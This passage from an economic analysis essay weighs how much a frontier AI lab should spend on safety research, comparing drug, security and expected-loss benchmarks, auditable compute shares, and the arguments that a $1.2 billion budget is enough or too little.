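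The mismatch of activities weakens the drug and security figures most. A fair comparison requires a definition of safety research that outsiders can apply. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that lets reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify a piece of work, even if those experts disagree about how much it helps capability. No one has shown that any definition meets that standard.

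When outsiders bear the harm, an average of what companies choose to spend is likely to be too low. Anthropic's structure reduces this problem a little. Its registration statement describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can elect most of the board. That board may approve more than the owners' $0.74 billion. But the structure doesn't make the company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

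Drug makers and banks can get quotes for known methods of protection, such as animal studies and firewalls, so their budgets reflect what protection costs. Nobody can quote a price for a method of controlling very capable AI. The right research budget could be far above or far below the drug share, and we can't tell which from the drug share itself.

An optimised number is only as good as its inputs, though it may look more trustworthy than one that came from habit. Gan's shares depend on an invented risk and a chosen sacrifice by customers. A legal requirement at least reflects what some regulator thought necessary for the public. The one-third figure has the weakest basis, since it came with no calculation.

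Unlike the expected-damage figures, the safety share is something auditors could check, at least for compute. Lifland's proposed reports would separate AI R&D, safety R&D and customer use, which is enough to calculate safety's share of research compute or of the total. Dean and Larsen want each report to include an estimated error rate and list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They would start by putting the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law. Counting published papers is a poor substitute for these reports. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate the labs' shares from public work, but one commenter objected that labs publish little of their research on frontier language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of other science, which makes its share hard to compare with other labs' shares.

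### Floor, ceiling, warning sign or none

A fixed share of R&D is a defensible basis for a minimum level of safety spending. It counts roughly the right activity, applies equally to every lab and is practical to audit. But the size of the share needs a separate justification, and the arguments for a third don't rule out 15%. A modest minimum with a strict definition of safety research would also give labs less reason to relabel other work as safety.

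The 37% rule can justify an upper limit on spending if the expected loss includes everyone's losses and returns diminish as Gordon and Loeb assumed. The rule fails if a lab must reach some threshold of understanding before research lowers the risk at all. In that case, it could be sensible to spend an amount equal to most of the expected loss.

Security averages work as a warning sign for spending on safeguard operations and on protecting a lab's own computers. A lab that spends 2% of its compute and infrastructure budget on the two combined should be able to explain why. These averages aren't useful for judging research spending. The drug shares could become a similar warning sign for the cost of testing finished models once good tests exist, but until then they have no defensible use in setting a research budget. The certification share has no defensible use there either, because nobody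 has measured it properly.

A government can treat expected damage as a warning sign. If it spends far less than even the cautious sum, it should have an explanation, such as a belief that research doesn't work. But the calculations are too sensitive to their assumptions to justify a particular target. Gan's model can't be used to justify any amount, because it assumes the regulator has already decided how much customers will give up. It is better evidence about timing. A lab that plans to raise its safety share later, when its models are more dangerous, should have a reason for waiting.

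### The best case that $1.2 billion is enough

The lab's budget of $1.2 billion a year is large in absolute terms. At $1 million per researcher, it would pay for 1,200 people, twice as many as Stephen McAleese counted in technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. The lab can also use what others publish. If four rivals each spend the same amount and share their findings, the lab benefits from $6 billion of research a year.

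More money may also buy little extra learning. Raising this lab's budget to one-third of R&D would multiply it by 5.6. If learning responded to the budget as it responds to compute in Gan's model, it would become only 1.7 times as fast. In a version of the model where nine-tenths of learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half, the same increase would speed up learning by just 14%.

Finally, the risk may be low. With $10 trillion at stake, $1.2 billion exceeds the 37% ceiling whenever the chance of disaster is less than about one in 3,000 a year. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 can argue that the lab already overspends, even if its research works well.

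### The best case that it is too little

The one-in-3,000 defence is based on damage of $10 trillion. If the disaster would kill every American, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million a life. The same argument would then work only if the risk were below about one in a million a year, and few people who study the question are confident that it is that low.

At the lab's assumed risk of one in 1,000, believing that $1.2 billion is enough also requires an unusual view of research. Under the halving formula used earlier, $1.2 billion is the best budget if each halving of the remaining risk costs either $250 million or about $6 billion, and it is too little at any cost in between. At $250 million, the research would already be removing 96% of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with nobody knowing how to make a convincing safety case. At about $6 billion, it would be removing only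 13%, and the lab would urgently need some other way to reduce the risk.

Money is not much of an obstacle. Going from $1.2 billion to Gan's constant share would cost $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic, according to Tully, generated about that much spare cash in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also signed infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel. A lab in that position will pay for its chips however it uses them, so giving more of them to safety researchers adds little to its bills but reduces its sales or slows its progress. The same contracts also put it under pressure to earn revenue from the chips. Heath thinks investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had announced its pause and monitoring costs as a listed company. A lab's reluctance to spend more may therefore be better evidence about its investors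 than about the value of the research.

Nobody knows what halving the risk costs, so a lab has to choose a budget without knowing. Suppose it thinks $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion are equally likely. The best single budget then depends heavily on the risk:

| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster | Best budget |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.16 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $12 billion |

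At one in 1,000, the lab should spend a little more than it does, but far less than the benchmark of one-third of its R&D. At one in 100, it should spend more than one-third.
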